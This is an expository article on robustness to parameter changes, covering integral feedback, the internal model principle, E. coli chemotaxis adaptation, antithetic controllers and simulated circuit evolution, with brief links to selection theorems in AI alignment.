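# Robustness to changes in a system's own parameters, in evolution and in neural network training

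## What it means for a function to survive changes to its own parameters

Parametric robustness is a system's ability to keep performing a function when the numbers that define the system change. In a living cell, those numbers include how fast enzymes work and how fast proteins break down. In an artificial neural network, they are the weights, the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into an output. The subject began in control engineering, the study of devices such as thermostats and autopilots that hold a quantity at a desired value. Systems biologists took it up when they found cellular circuits that return a quantity to an exact level even though the circuits' reaction rates vary widely.

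Researchers have proved that every circuit of that exact kind must contain an integrator, a mechanism that adds up past errors and pushes back until the error is gone. Evolution also exposes organisms to changes in their own parameters, through mutation, and engineers do the same to neural networks during training when they switch off units at random, add noise to weights or round them to fewer digits. Whether these processes push a system toward a predictable internal mechanism, as the proofs might suggest, depends on details that the word "robust" often leaves unspecified.

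### Inputs, parameters and wiring

A parameter is a number that belongs to the system itself, such as a reaction rate or a network weight, whereas an input, such as the temperature around a bacterium, comes from outside. Wiring is the pattern of which components act on which. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* (Szekely, Sheftel and colleagues, 2013) describes the wiring as the arrows of a circuit diagram and the parameters as the numbers on the arrows. A mutation that slows an enzyme changes a parameter, while one that deletes the enzyme changes the wiring by removing arrows.

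A system can be robust to some of these changes and fragile to others. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, therefore defines robustness in terms of a specific property and a specific set of disturbances. His example is the telephone amplifier of the 1920s, whose vacuum tubes drifted so much that staff had to readjust it every hour. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Labs fed a fraction β of the output back into the input with its sign reversed. If A is the amplification without feedback, the amplification with feedback is A/(1 + Aβ), which is close to 1/β when A is large. With β = 0.1, halving A from 1,000 to 500 lowers the amplification with feedback only from 9.90 to 9.80, but a 10% change in β changes it by roughly 10%. Khammash points out that this sensitivity is desirable, since there would be no way to set the amplification if it were robust to every parameter.

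### One circuit, built two ways

Consider a circuit whose output y should rest at a set point y0, whatever the input u. The simplest design is cancellation. The input reaches the output by two routes, one that adds au and one that subtracts bu, so that the settled output is

y = y0 + (a − b)u.

If a = b = 1, the output does not depend on the input u. If a then rises by 10%, the output shifts by 0.5 when u = 5 and by 5 when u = 50. The circuit is perfectly robust to its input only while a and b happen to match.

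Cells contain a relative of this design, the incoherent feedforward loop, in which a signal raises a response by one route and lowers it by another. *Systems Biology*, an article on engineering methods in the study of cell signaling, works through a version in which the two routes divide instead of subtracting. The response then settles at a ratio of rate constants that does not depend on the input. A 10% increase in one of those constants moves this resting level by about 10%, but the level still does not depend on the input. The circuit's ability to return to its resting level after a stimulus therefore survives a change in the rates, although the particular level does not.

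Integral feedback is the other way to build the circuit. It uses a variable z that opposes the input and changes for as long as there is an error:

y = au − z, dz/dt = k(y − y0).

The variable z stops changing only when y = y0, a condition that does not depend on a or k. With y0 = 1, a = 1 and u = 5, z settles at 4. If a then rises by 10%, the output jumps to 1.5, and the error shrinks in proportion to e^(−kt). With k = 1, the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.025 after three units of time. The output eventually returns to exactly 1 because z rises to 4.5, which offsets the change in a. Szekely and colleagues model the heat-shock response of the bacterium *E. coli* with nearly this circuit. Temperature is the input, the quantity of unfolded proteins is the output, and z represents the repair proteins that heat induces.

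Even this robustness has limits. A negative k makes the error grow instead of shrink, and changing y0, which is also a parameter, changes the output. If z is a quantity of protein, it cannot fall below zero, which in the example rules out any a below 0.2.

The output is no longer fully robust if z also leaks away at a small rate ℓ, as real proteins do, so that dz/dt = k(y − y0) − ℓz. With k = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, the same 10% rise in a now shifts the settled output by about 0.045, one eleventh of the shift with cancellation. *(Im)Perfect robustness and adaptation of metabolic networks* reports the same effect in a simulation of a more realistic model of metabolism. After a 20% change in one enzyme's rate, the regulated quantities returned exactly to their old levels when the controlling enzyme broke down at a constant rate, whatever its concentration. When the breakdown rose with the enzyme's concentration,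 as the leak rises with z, and had a rate constant of 0.2, they settled 3% and 4% away from those levels. The leak can be described as either a change of wiring, which adds an arrow from z to itself, or a change in a parameter that used to be zero, since the equation is the same in both cases.

The perturbation class has to be explicit. It is the set of parameter changes, including their timing, that a theorem, a mutation process or a training method considers. If a rises steadily by 0.01 per unit of time instead of jumping once, the integral circuit has a permanent error of 0.05. The internal model principle, a result from control theory, covers this dependence on the perturbation class: a regulator that robustly rejects a class of disturbances must contain a part able to generate that class. *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023)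 explains that this part is an integrator when parameter changes stay constant once they have happened. In the toy circuit, z holds its value when the error is zero, so it can match a constant disturbance of any size.

### Theorems about what a system must contain

A necessity theorem proves that every system with a given capacity has a given structure. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, argued for a conclusion of this form about the sensing circuit of bacteria. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a general theorem that perfect regulation that survives parameter changes requires both error feedback and an internal model. The proof assumes what Wonham calls "rich parameter perturbation", meaning that the parameters vary widely enough to take the outside world and the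 controlled equipment through all their possible states. Some assumption of this kind is needed because, if a and b never changed, the cancellation circuit would regulate perfectly without an integrator.

A selection theorem is a result about what structure to expect in systems produced by a given kind of selection or training. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed the search for such results as a research program in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In Wentworth's formulation, a selection theorem establishes "what agent type signatures will be selected for in some broad class of environments". A type signature here describes an agent's main components, what passes between them, and how they are embedded in the underlying physical or numerical system. The selecting process may be natural selection, machine learning or economic competition.

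Training produces a working network but no explanation of how it works, so AI researchers who want to understand the network have to search its weights with little idea of what they are looking for. With a good selection theorem, they could predict what they would find. A necessity theorem provides half of a selection theorem. The other half is a separate argument that training requires the capacity in question, and requires it strongly enough.

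Most theorems of this sort about agents derive structure from variety in the agent's tasks or surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goals in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that anyone who can query an agent competent at a wide range of multi-step goals can recover the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each next state. The error in a recovered probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the number of steps in the hardest goals and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. This bound is 0.1 for a flawless agent when n = 51 and P = 0.5. They also prove that no such recovery is possible for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes.

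*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) adds several possible environments, and the agent does not know which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and near-optimal behavior passes through that state in both, the agent's memory in that state must differ between the two environments.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires competence only on average, not on every task, and reduces prediction to betting. Suppose an agent bets on whether some event will follow a sequence of actions, and the true probability is 75%. If it makes the wrong bet with probability w, its success rate falls below the best achievable rate by a fraction 2w/3 of that rate. An average shortfall of 5% on such bets therefore means that it bets wrong at most 7.5% of the time. If two histories call for opposite bets but leave the agent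 in the same memory state, the agent treats both alike and must do badly on at least one. Low average regret (a small average shortfall from the best possible score) thus rules out memories that merge such histories.

How much structure an agent must have depends on what the tests measure. A bet at even odds shows only whether a probability is above or below one half, so the agent need not represent the probability itself. Nayebi shows that the probability can be recovered if the same bet is offered at many different odds. He concludes more generally that no theorem can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. Likewise, all three papers treat the agent as a fixed rule that maps histories and goals to actions, and nothing disturbs that rule, so their theorems give no reason to expect an agent to contain machinery for coping with damage to its own weights.

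### Mutation, training and the shape of a minimum

Natural selection and network training both disturb parameters, but in different ways. A mutation is a heritable change in an organism's genome and can alter parameters or wiring. A genome's fitness is roughly the expected number of surviving offspring of an organism that carries it, so fitter genomes tend to spread.

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly a network performs on its training examples. In gradient descent, the training program repeatedly computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The process tends toward a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small step lowers the loss further. The slope is zero at a minimum, so how much a small disturbance to the weights raises the loss depends on the curvature.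 The Hessian is the table of second derivatives that describes this curvature, with one entry for each weight alone and one for each pair of weights. The sum of the single-weight entries, called the Hessian trace, is a common measure of sharpness.

The toy circuit also has a Hessian if the loss is the squared error of its settled output. At u = 5 the cancellation circuit has loss 25(a − b)², with second derivatives of 50 for a and 50 for b, a mixed derivative of −50, and so a trace of 100. Its minima lie along the line a = b. From any point on that line, changing both parameters by the same amount leaves the loss at zero, while changing either one alone by 0.1 raises it to 0.25. The integral circuit's settled loss is zero for every a and every positive k, so it has no curvature in those two directions. Both designs reach the same lowest loss, so a process that used only that loss could not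 tell them apart, but one that kept perturbing the parameter a could.

Wentworth separates the two kinds of insensitivity in a follow-up post, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021). A "broad" optimum tolerates changes in the system's own parameters, and a "robust" optimum tolerates changes in the environment. Wentworth argues that natural selection can hardly find an optimum that is not broad, because a population will not reach even a very fit design if every nearby genome is unfit. The same should hold for gradient descent. Wentworth expects broad optima to have definite internal structure, in particular modularity. Charlie Steiner objected in a comment that evolution also seems to favor the opposite, genomes in which a small mutation produces a large and sometimes useful change, such as a whole extra body segment. Wentworth's argument about what selection can find looks sound,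 but it only requires optima to be broad enough to find, and the cancellation circuit with its valley may well be broad enough.

### Four questions for every case

How close a biological or artificial case comes to the assumptions of the theorems depends on four things.

1. What does the process perturb, and by how much? The duration of a change counts along with its size. An integrator needs time to act, and a change that reverses at the next moment gives it none.

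2. Must the function survive exactly, or only on average? The leaky circuit fails an exact requirement and passes almost any average one. The integral circuit itself is exact only after it has settled, so a loss that also counts the first moments after a disturbance would charge it something.

3. How strong is the pressure compared with the other pressures present? In the model of Szekely and colleagues, repair proteins cost the cell resources. Selection for economy alone would lead to a cell that makes none of them, and so has no feedback. Real circuits lie somewhere between that extreme and the most effective response.

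4. Does the requirement force one structure, or only favor it among several? Redundancy, in which several parts can do the same job, is the usual rival to feedback. Replace the single route a of the cancellation circuit with a hundred parallel routes of strength 0.01 each. A 10% change in one of them now shifts the output by 0.005 instead of 0.5, and independent random errors of about 10% in all hundred typically shift it by about 0.05. That is close to what the leaky integrator achieved, and there is no feedback anywhere in the circuit.

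## Bacterial chemotaxis and the theorems that require integral feedback

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis, swimming toward chemicals that attract it, such as the amino acid aspartate. It swims in runs of about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. The cell is too small to compare the attractant's concentration at its two ends, so it compares the concentration over time. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so the run lasts longer.

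This works only if the cell can ignore the background level. When attractant rises suddenly and then stays constant, the tumbling frequency drops at once but returns to its old value within minutes, so the cell can detect the next change. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a teaching text, this happens over more than five orders of magnitude of attractant concentration. Biologists call it robust perfect adaptation when an output returns exactly to its set point after a lasting disturbance, without fine-tuned parameters. Chemotaxis was the first case in which they tested this idea by changing the parameters of living cells.

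### How methylation accumulates the error

Receptor complexes on the cell's surface bind the attractant. Each complex switches between active and inactive states, and active complexes send the signal that makes the cell tumble. Binding attractant makes a complex less likely to be active, while methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptor, make it more likely. The enzymes CheR and CheB attach and remove these tags, respectively, both slowly compared with the binding of attractant.

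Let M be the amount of methylated receptor and A the amount of active receptor. Suppose that only methylated receptors can be active, each with probability p, so that A = pM. Adding attractant lowers p. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, worked out two conditions under which A nevertheless returns to its old value. CheR must work at saturation, meaning that it always has more untagged receptors available than it can handle and so attaches tags at a constant rate V_R. CheB must act only on active receptors, so that its rate depends on A alone. Then

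dM/dt = V_R − V_B·A/(K + A),

where V_B is the top speed of CheB and K is the amount of active receptor at which CheB reaches half that speed. M stops changing only when

A = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R).

This resting value does not depend on p, so the attractant cannot change it. With K = 1, V_R = 1 and V_B = 3, A rests at 0.5, and if p = 0.5, M rests at 1. A dose of attractant that halves p also halves A, to 0.25. CheB then slows down while CheR continues at the same rate, so M rises until it reaches 2 and A returns to 0.5. Methylation therefore has the same role as z in the integral circuit of the previous section.

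The result requires both conditions. If CheB removed tags from inactive receptors as readily as from active ones, its rate would depend on M instead of A. M would then settle at a fixed value, and A would stay low for as long as the attractant was present. Biocircuits analyzes a similar circuit, in which CheB also acts on the less active receptors, and finds that it adapts exactly only if the enzyme concentrations suit one particular pair of attractant levels. If CheR were not saturated, it would slow down as M rose and untagged receptors became scarce, which would have the same effect as a leak in the integrator.

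*Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, which compares *E. coli* with the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, avoids the need for saturation by assuming that CheR binds only inactive receptors. The rate of tagging then falls as activity rises, while the rate of tag removal increases. The two rates are equal at only one level of activity, which does not depend on the concentration of attractant.

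Earlier models had obtained adaptation by choosing the rate constants precisely. Barkai and Leibler simulated 6,157 randomly altered versions of a fuller model, with several methylation sites, nine rate constants and three protein concentrations. When they changed every parameter at random by a factor of two, more than 80% of the resulting systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. Changing one rate constant at a time, they could vary most of them by several orders of magnitude and still get near-perfect adaptation. But the time the system needed to adapt varied widely.

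### Changing the enzyme level in living cells

Alon, Surette and colleagues tested these predictions in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis* (1999). They engineered bacteria whose production of CheR depended on IPTG, a chemical they could add in chosen amounts, and filmed the cells before and after a saturating dose of attractant. The table gives some of their measurements, as digitized by Biocircuits. A precision of 1 means that the tumbling frequency returned exactly to its value before the dose.

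| CheR, relative to normal | Steady tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 9.0 | 0.82 |
| 2.2 | 0.50 | 4.9 | 0.83 |
| 5.7 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The steady tumbling frequency more than tripled over this range and the adaptation time fell by a factor of 22, but the precision had no clear trend. The simple equation accounts for all three. More CheR raises V_R and therefore the resting activity. A saturating dose shuts down nearly all the receptors, which leaves CheB with almost nothing to act on. Recovery then proceeds at CheR's constant rate, so the adaptation time should be inversely proportional to the amount of CheR. In the digitized data, the product of CheR level and adaptation time stays between about 6 and 11 minutes while the CheR level changes almost fifteenfold. Cells with no CheR did not tumble.

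The experiment supports the claim that cells can still return to their set point when the amount of CheR changes. It does not support the broader claim that chemotaxis is robust to CheR, because the amount of CheR helps to determine the set point, which moved. The precision values also scatter by almost 20% around 1, so they are compatible with exact adaptation but could not have revealed a small leak.

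Barkai and Leibler had already pointed to the same pattern in unmodified bacteria. Genetically identical cells all adapt, even though they differ considerably in tumbling frequency and adaptation time. These differences plausibly arise because proteins such as CheR are so scarce that their numbers vary by chance from cell to cell. Barkai and Leibler also argued that a robust mechanism helps explain how bacterial populations tolerate genetic variation, which can alter reaction rates. This argument rests on plausibility and does not show that mutations created the pressure for a robust mechanism.

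A year after the experiment, Yi and colleagues identified the mechanism as integral feedback. They showed that it follows from the structure of the Barkai-Leibler model and does not depend on particular values of its constants. They also argued that robust perfect adaptation requires some form of integral control, and later theorems made this argument precise.

### Why exact regulation needs an integrator

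When a regulator has brought its output back to the set point after a lasting disturbance, the error it receives is zero, just as it was before the disturbance, but its correction has to be different. In the integral circuit of the previous section, z had to be 4.5 instead of 4 after the parameter a had risen by 10%. Since the error is the same in both situations, the difference must come from an integrator, a variable inside the regulator that can rest at any value while the error is zero and changes whenever the error is not zero. If the disturbance grows steadily, the correction has to grow while the error stays at zero, and this takes two integrators, one feeding the other.

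The internal model principle turns this reasoning into a general theorem. Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, stress that the disturbance and the rest of the system can affect the internal model only through the output. They count a mutation as a constant disturbance, like a changed environment or a new signal. No single proof of the principle covers every system. According to *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, mathematicians have proved it for all linear systems and for nonlinear systems where the disturbance enters in a simple additive or proportional way, and each further version needs its own proof.

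An integrator is harder to build from chemical reactions than from electronics. *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks* (Xiao and Doyle, 2018) shows that a cell cannot integrate an error directly in the concentration of one kind of molecule. Under the equation dz/dt = k(y − y0), for example, z falls at the rate k·y0 when y is zero, even if there is no z left, and no reaction can remove molecules that are not there. A cell can approximate the integral by saturating the enzymes that break z down, so that they work at a constant speed. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes this as the usual assumption. A cell can also spread the integral over several kinds of molecule.

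### The theorem on maximal adaptation

The antithetic controller is a small network that spreads the integral over two molecules, z1 and z2, which bind and destroy each other. The cell makes z1 at a constant rate μ and makes z2 at a rate θx, in proportion to the output x. The molecule z1 in turn drives the production of x:

dz1/dt = μ − η·z1·z2

dz2/dt = θx − η·z1·z2

dx/dt = g·z1 − h·x

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the term for mutual destruction:

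d(z1 − z2)/dt = μ − θx.

The difference z1 − z2 is therefore an integrator, and it stops changing only when x = μ/θ. With μ = 10 and θ = 2, x settles at 5 whatever the other rates are, as long as the system stays stable. If η = 10 and g = h = 1, z1 settles at 5 and z2 at 0.2. Doubling h, the rate at which the cell loses x, eventually moves z1 to 10 and z2 to 0.1, and x returns to 5. Raising θ by 10%, to 2.2, permanently lowers x to 4.55. Araujo and Liotta report that bacteria contain pairs of proteins that work this way, sigma factors and anti-sigma factors, and that engineers have built synthetic versions.

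Gupta and Khammash (2022), in *Universal structural requirements for maximal robust perfect adaptation in biomolecular networks*, studied which networks have this property in general. Adaptation is maximal if the resting level of the output depends on only two reaction parameters, the fewest possible. Multiplying every rate by the same factor changes the network's speed but not its resting levels. If the output's resting level depended on only one rate constant, this scaling would change it, so at least two are needed.

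The theorem uses the stoichiometric matrix S, a table of how many molecules of each species each reaction adds or removes. The last two columns belong to the reactions whose parameters may affect the set point. For the antithetic controller, S is as follows.

| | x made | x lost | z1 and z2 destroyed | z1 made | z2 made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| z2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
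| x | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A stable network shows maximal robust perfect adaptation if and only if it meets two conditions. First, there must be a list of weights q, one for each species, and a positive number κ such that

qᵀS = (0, …, 0, κ, −1).

In other words, the weighted sum of the rows must be zero in every column except the last two. Second, the ratio of the last reaction's rate to the previous reaction's rate must not depend on any concentration except the output's. The antithetic controller satisfies the first condition with q = (1, −1, 0) and κ = 1, since the first row minus the second is (0, 0, 0, 1, −1). It satisfies the second because the ratio of the two rates is θx/μ.

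One direction of the proof takes a single line. Let r_a and r_b be the rates of the last two reactions, and let z = q·x be the weighted sum of all the concentrations (here x stands for the whole list of them). All the other reactions cancel out of its rate of change, which leaves

dz/dt = κ·r_a − r_b = r_a·(κ − r_b/r_a).

So z is an integrator. A stable network settles to a steady state, where r_b/r_a must equal κ, and this fixes the output level.

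The other direction, which makes this a necessity theorem, depends on the flows through the network at rest. A pattern of flows is balanced if every species gains exactly as much as it loses, and a suitable choice of the other rate constants will make the network rest in any balanced pattern. If two balanced patterns had different ratios of r_b to r_a, they would generally require different output levels even with the last two parameters unchanged, and the adaptation would not be robust. The ratio must therefore be the same number κ in every balanced pattern, and by linear algebra the weights q then exist. The second condition is necessary for a similar reason. If the ratio also depended on some other species, a change in the level of that species would change the output. This sketch omits stability and the details of the rate laws, which a full proof must address.

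Gupta and Khammash assumed that the network conserves no total amounts and that the last two rates are proportional to the concentrations of their reactants. *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* removes both assumptions. It also replaces the search for q with a count, for networks in which the output is the only species that can affect the rates of the last two reactions. The count leaves out the output and those two reactions. If the network conserves no totals, the count is the number of remaining reactions, minus the number of remaining species, minus the number of independent ways in which the remaining reactions can offset one another. Adaptation is maximal exactly when the count is zero. The antithetic controller has three remaining reactions, two remaining species (z1 and z2), and one way to offset, since making x and losing x cancel,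 so its count is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The count includes no rate constants, so in this class of networks the capacity to adapt depends only on the wiring.

### Feedback modules and feedforward modules

In *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, Araujo and Liotta (2018) studied a requirement less demanding than maximal adaptation. One output must return to its set point after a lasting change in one input. They proved that every network with this property, however large, decomposes into modules of just two classes.

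In an opposer module, at least one component inside a feedback loop accumulates the difference between some quantity and its resting value. The chemotaxis circuit and the antithetic controller are both opposer modules. In a balancer module, the signal splits at one component, travels along parallel routes and meets again at another, where the effects of the routes cancel. The components along these routes must settle at levels that are linear functions of the level of the component where the signal splits. Incoherent feedforward loops are the simplest balancer modules. Only networks with at least five components can combine the two classes. If the same component receives the input and delivers the output, the signal has no parallel routes to take, so the network must use an opposer module.

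The presence of feedforward circuits in this list looks like a contradiction, because the internal model principle demands an integrator and a feedforward circuit has no obvious place for one. The integrator appears after a change of coordinates. Take a circuit in which an input u raises the output y directly and also raises a second component B, which speeds up the removal of y:

dB/dt = u − B

dy/dt = u − B·y

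At rest B = u, so y = 1 for any positive input. Now define z = y − B. The input cancels out, and

dz/dt = B − B·y = B(1 − y).

Thus z integrates the error 1 − y, weighted by the positive quantity B. The quantity z is not the amount of any molecule, and nothing in the circuit measures y and feeds the measurement back to B. *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* notes that this is typical, and that the change of coordinates is often nonlinear and so harder to guess than this one. The principle guarantees a structure in the equations, which may or may not correspond to a separate part of the circuit.

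In the feedforward circuit, a 10% change in any of the four rate constants (all set to 1 above) moves the resting level by about 10%, as in the feedforward loop of the previous section. In the antithetic controller, only changes in μ and θ have this effect. The literature counts both circuits as robustly adapting, although only the antithetic controller keeps its set point under most changes in its own parameters.

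### What the theorems take for granted

The theorem applies only if the network is stable. The antithetic controller as written above always settles, but suppose that z1 first drives an intermediate molecule, such as messenger RNA, which then drives x. If this molecule and x are both lost at rate 1, the mutual destruction is very fast and θ = 2, the circuit is stable only while the product of the two production rates is below 1. Above that value, the concentrations keep oscillating and x never settles at 5, even though the integrator and the weights q are still there. The theorem therefore covers every lasting parameter change that leaves the network stable, and the size of this perturbation class depends on the network.

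The theorems also require the wiring to stay the same. The entries in S are whole numbers, so they do not drift by a few percent as a reaction rate can, but a mutation can add or remove a column. If one molecule of z1 destroyed two molecules of z2 instead of one, κ would be 2 and x would settle at 10. Araujo and Liotta give an example in which evolution puts production of the constantly made protein, here z1, partly under the control of another protein. The output then follows the level of this new regulator, and perfect adaptation is lost unless the regulator is held at a set point. They show that a second integral controller acting on the regulator would restore perfect adaptation.

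Growth causes the same kind of change, but less obviously. A growing cell dilutes all its proteins, which adds two reactions to the antithetic controller, the loss of z1 and the loss of z2. The theorem's count is now 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, because destroying one pair has the same effect as diluting away one molecule of each. The exact property requires a count of zero, so any dilution, however slow, removes it.

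The size of the resulting error is another matter. In the leaky integral circuit of the previous section, where z leaks away at a rate ℓ, the output settles at

y = (y0 + (ℓ/k)·au)/(1 + ℓ/k).

With ℓ/k = 0.01, au = 5 and y0 = 1, y settles near 1.04. If au rises to 50, y settles near 1.49. The error grows smoothly with the leak, so there is no threshold at which the circuit suddenly stops regulating.

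This smoothness weakens what we can conclude from good but inexact regulation. When the leaky circuit is at rest, z equals (k/ℓ)(y − y0), which is 100 times the error. A circuit that accumulated nothing and set z to 100 times the current error would also rest at 1.04. The telephone amplifier that Khammash describes works this way, using strong feedback without memory to make errors small. An integrator is necessary for an error of exactly zero, but it is only one of several ways to achieve an error of 4%.

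Natural adaptation may well be inexact. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. Mello and Tu (2003), in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, studied a more detailed model than Barkai and Leibler's, which included the steps between the receptor and the motor. They needed six conditions for mathematically perfect adaptation. One is that attractant does not affect the activity of receptors with no methyl groups or with all four. Another is that the ratio between the speeds of the two enzymes is the same at every level of methylation. Near-perfect adaptation was still possible when some of these conditions failed, and it occurred across a much larger region of parameter space.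 Mello and Tu concluded that this larger region is essential to explaining the robustness of real bacteria. They also questioned whether CheR is saturated.

Even when adaptation is exact and maximal, the set point still depends on two parameters, because something has to determine it, as in Khammash's amplifier. The antithetic controller has five rate constants (μ, θ, η, g and h), so if mutations affected each equally often, 40% would move the set point. The proportion falls as the controlled network grows, because the number of parameters that determine the set point stays at two.

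A last assumption concerns which parameter changes are physically possible. In *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems*, Franco and Velázquez (2026) consider chemical systems that exchange neither matter nor energy with their surroundings, apart from the signal. The rates in such a system must satisfy detailed balance, which means that at equilibrium every reaction runs forward as often as backward. They allow only parameter changes that preserve this balance, a smaller class than in the other theorems. They prove that even then these closed systems generally cannot adapt robustly, except when, roughly speaking, the signal and the output share no ingredients. Systems that exchange substances with their surroundings can adapt robustly. Integral control in a cell thus usually needs a continuing supply of energy or materials, and whether selection favors it can depend on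 whether the benefit outweighs that use.

### Protein levels that rise and fall together

The experiment on CheR changed one protein at a time, but in natural *E. coli* the levels of the chemotaxis proteins mostly tend to rise and fall together, because the cell controls their genes jointly. Biologists who attached fluorescent labels to two of these proteins found that their levels varied strongly together and only weakly independently. They then worked out which network of protein interactions would keep the cell's output unchanged when all the protein levels rise by the same factor.

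The receptors pass this test in the simplest model, because V_R is proportional to the amount of CheR and V_B to the amount of CheB, so doubling both leaves the resting activity K·V_R/(V_B − V_R) unchanged. Active receptors cause phosphate to attach to the protein CheY, which then makes the motors tumble the cell. In *E. coli*, the enzyme CheZ removes the phosphate. Doubling all the proteins doubles CheZ too, so the signal to the motors stays the same. If CheY instead lost its phosphate spontaneously, at a fixed rate, the doubling would roughly double the signal.

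According to the analysis, CheR must also work at saturation, and only small fractions of CheY and of the enzyme that supplies its phosphate can carry phosphate at any time. CheB also becomes more active when it receives phosphate, but no enzyme can remove that phosphate, or active CheB would no longer increase in step with the other proteins. The known chemotaxis pathway of *E. coli* fits these conditions. An additional feedback loop, through the phosphate on CheB, reduces the errors that arise when protein levels vary independently.

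The same researchers tested the prediction on cells that produced more of all the chemotaxis proteins, up to 6.6 times the normal level. These cells could still perform chemotaxis, and their CheY signal stayed within the narrow range to which the motors respond. The system was less robust to reduced protein levels. At half the normal level, only five of 25 cells switched the direction of their motors.

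CheY and CheZ achieve this by cancellation, without an integrator. In the cancellation circuit of the previous section, any mismatch between the parameters a and b ruined the regulation, but changing both by the same factor did no harm. Because the genes for CheY and CheZ are controlled together, the levels of the two proteins mostly change by the same factor. The researchers speculated that robustness to such variation benefits a population and is under selection. If so, selection has favored wiring that copes with the parameter changes cells commonly undergo, a far smaller class than the arbitrary changes in the theorems.

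### How exact the adaptation of *E. coli* is

Later measurements showed that *E. coli* does not always return to its set point. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) tested eight attractants over a range of concentrations, using a fluorescent signal that directly tracks pathway activity. For all eight, recovery became less complete as the stimulus became stronger. Adaptation was somewhat more precise for aspartate and a close chemical relative than for the others. This agrees with earlier reports of high precision for aspartate but suggests that aspartate is an exception.

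The likely cause is that the integrator reaches its limit. A receptor has only four or five sites for methyl groups, and as these fill up, CheR runs short of places to attach more. In the simple equation, suppose the total amount of receptor is 5 and a strong dose lowers p to 0.05. Returning A to its set point of 0.5 would require M = 10, which is more than the total. Even with every receptor methylated, A could reach only 0.25. Neumann and colleagues supported this explanation with a mutant that lacks CheB, so its receptors are almost fully methylated. At high concentrations, the precision of normal cells declined in parallel with the activity of the mutant. However, normal cells already adapted imprecisely at somewhat lower concentrations, where fully methylated receptors could still have compensated, as expected if CheR slows down before the sites are completely full.

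Neumann and colleagues then simulated 4,000 cells swimming toward a peak of attractant to find out how much imprecision matters. Reducing the precision to about 60% hardly changed how fast the cells climbed toward the peak. Below that, cells tumbled so rarely that they could barely follow the gradient. Climbing therefore requires only modest precision from the regulator. In the toy circuit, feedback without any memory reaches 60% precision when its correction is only 1.5 times the error, because it then removes 60% of any disturbance.

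Staying at the peak required more precision, and even a modest loss of it spread the simulated cells noticeably more widely around the peak. How much precision selection requires may thus depend on whether the bacteria live among short-lived gradients, as they may in the gut, or benefit from gathering at a lasting source. For some chemicals, precise adaptation could even be harmful. *E. coli* adapted especially poorly to the amino acids serine and cysteine. Adaptation deteriorated at concentrations above about 0.1 millimolar, and at those concentrations both amino acids also slowed the bacteria's growth in a minimal medium. Neumann and colleagues suggest that evolution may have selected the imprecision itself, because it keeps the bacteria from gathering where these amino acids would harm them.

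## Adaptation circuits evolved in simulation

The theorems of the previous section describe what a perfectly adapting circuit must contain, but not whether evolution would find one. Simulations can address that question by scoring model circuits on how well they adapt, copying the best ones with random changes, and repeating the cycle for many generations. Such a search can only find circuits that are able to adapt, so it helps to know first which ones those are.

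### A map of three-enzyme circuits

Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, searched every possible wiring of three enzymes, A, B and C. The input acts on A, and C is the output. Each enzyme may activate, inhibit or have no effect on each of the three, itself included, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 wirings. In 16,038 of them, the input can affect the output. For each of these, they drew 10,000 random sets of rate constants and simulated a 20% rise in the input. A circuit passed if its output first changed by more than 20% and then settled within 2% of its old level. About one in 10,000 of the 160 million simulated circuits passed.

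A wiring's robustness was measured by its Q-value, the number of its 10,000 parameter sets that passed. Only 395 wirings had a Q-value above 10, and each of these contains at least one of two patterns. The first is a negative feedback loop in which the circuit's response changes a buffer node, B, which then pushes the response back. The second is an incoherent feedforward loop in which A acts on C both directly and through a proportioner node, B, with opposite signs. B stays proportional to A, so the two effects cancel. These patterns correspond to the opposer and balancer modules of the previous section. Bhattacharya, Raman and Tangirala (2022) also derived this division in *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches*.

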